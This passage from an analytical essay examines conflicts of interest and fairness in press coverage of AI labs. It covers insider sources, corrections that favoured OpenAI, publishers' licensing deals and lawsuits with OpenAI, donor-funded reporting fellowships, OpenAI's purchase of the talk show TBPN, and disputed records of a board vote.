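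Roon gave no figures and still worked for OpenAI. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI does worthwhile alignment research but doubted that it would be enough for superintelligence. Still, readers who knew only about the closed teams would have learned something from Roon's post. The New Yorker's reporters had asked to interview safety researchers, so OpenAI was partly responsible for the lack of satisfied researchers in the coverage.

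Some employees who stay also agree with those who leave. Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers publicly supported much of what Coxon had said. Lambert thought a substantial group of lab employees held similar views, though perhaps not a majority.

Quoting more staff would not satisfy every critic. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Lambert wrote that people at the labs have a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. These are reasons to doubt insiders' predictions, but not their accounts of what they witnessed. Leike, for example, could know that his team was short of computing power even if he was wrong about superintelligence.

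### Do reporters punish candour?

If reporters treat every change of policy as a betrayal, a company may decide it is safer to leave a promise in place that it doesn't intend to honour. Williams and Freund came close to making this criticism when they preferred Anthropic's honesty about its limits to an empty pledge, though they did not blame the press.

OpenAI could cite the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog used the company's own admissions against it within days. Google could cite the headlines saying it had "quietly" dropped its weapons pledge.

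However, people who relied on a promise need to know when a company withdraws it, even if it does so politely. Labs that signed the Seoul commitments had also agreed to disclose and explain such changes, so doing so was expected of them. Anthropic did not become more secretive about its edits after TIME's critical story in February 2026, and it published marked-up copies of its April and May revisions. Reporters could still be fairer by making clear near the top of a story whether the company announced the change and what replaced the old promise.

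### Which mistakes get corrected?

Some of the best-known corrections to this coverage benefited OpenAI. For example, Engadget reversed its headline about the Preparedness team, and Fortune reworded one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies have press officers who read stories about them and ask for changes. Mistakes that no company has much reason to challenge, such as reporting that Coxon worked at Anthropic for three years when it was four months, can spread more easily. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of the coverage's accuracy.

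### Publishers that sell to OpenAI, and publishers that sue it

Many publishers have licensing deals with OpenAI, which pays to use their articles in its products. Others are suing it for using their work without permission. Publishers with deals have a reason to go easy on OpenAI, and those suing it have a reason to be harsh, but outlets in both groups have published damaging stories about it.

| Outlet | Connection with OpenAI | Later story or article |
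|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Licensing deal, April 2024 | Safety tests cut from months to days, April 2025 |
| The Wall Street Journal | Owner's licensing deal, May 2024 | Dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026 |
| The Atlantic | Licensing deal, May 2024 | David Robinson's criticism of AI companies, October 2026 |
| The New Yorker | Owner's licensing deal, August 2024 | Investigation of Altman, April 2026 |
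| The New York Times | Lawsuit since December 2023 | Ignored security warnings, September 2026 |

These examples show that a deal does not prevent critical reporting, but they don't show whether editors have softened or dropped other stories. Some journalists have openly criticized their own employers' deals. Damon Beres of The Atlantic called his magazine's deal a "devil's bargain", and Vox's editorial director, Bryan Walsh, was also critical, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*.

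The New York Times is suing OpenAI and would benefit if readers thought badly of the company, but it generally mentions the lawsuit in articles about OpenAI. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the Times has signed an agreement with another AI company, so it isn't opposed to all of them.

OpenAI also gives newsrooms money. In 2024 it and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme to help local news organisations use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Five more organisations joined the next year, including the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the owner of The Boston Globe, the Lenfest Institute (2025) announced. Their projects included attracting subscribers and sorting tips from the public. The grant did not stop Newsday, one of the first recipients, from later suing both companies alongside The Seattle Times, as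 the blog post *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI* reported.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism keeps a public tracker of these lawsuits, deals and grants. Researchers could use it to compare an outlet's stories about OpenAI before and after a deal, but no published study appears to have done so.

### Reporters paid by donors

Donors worried about AI also pay some reporters' salaries, through the Tarbell Center fellowships that OpenAI complained about to NBC. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows for signs of influence and reported in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent topics.

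That is weak evidence, because the newspaper gave no count and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. The topics the newspaper listed also included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, and data centres' energy use, which are the kinds of present harms that critics accuse the press of neglecting.

The money can still affect coverage without anyone directing a story. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A donor who pays for an AI reporter while a newsroom is shrinking helps decide which subjects it can cover. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

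Tarbell publishes its donors' names. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Tani described as having ties to Anthropic. A fellow's story about OpenAI can therefore raise questions about the donor's ties to a competitor as well as the donors' views on risk. Tani disclosed that Semafor had its own conflict, having briefly employed a fellow, and advised editors to "think twice" about such arrangements. An expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

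### Companies and sources with a stake

In 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show. The contract gave TBPN control over its guests and topics, but the show would report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political strategy. Mowshowitz did not believe it could stay independent. TBPN had never been particularly critical, as the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford observed, so a change in its coverage would be hard to detect. Mowshowitz wrote that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias and the appearance of it.

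Sources can also have a stake in a story. The New Yorker drew on Dario Amodei's notes about his clashes with Altman at OpenAI, and noted that Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. If he wrote the notes at the time, they are better evidence than his memory, because Anthropic did not yet exist.

Holden Karnofsky, the board member whose vote on OpenAI's for-profit conversion is disputed, is Amodei's brother-in-law, which the article also disclosed. OpenAI's minutes record that he abstained, while notes from the time record that he voted against. OpenAI has as much of a stake in the minutes as Anthropic's allies have in the notes. Testimony from others at the meeting would help more than either document. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, but those employees have an interest too.
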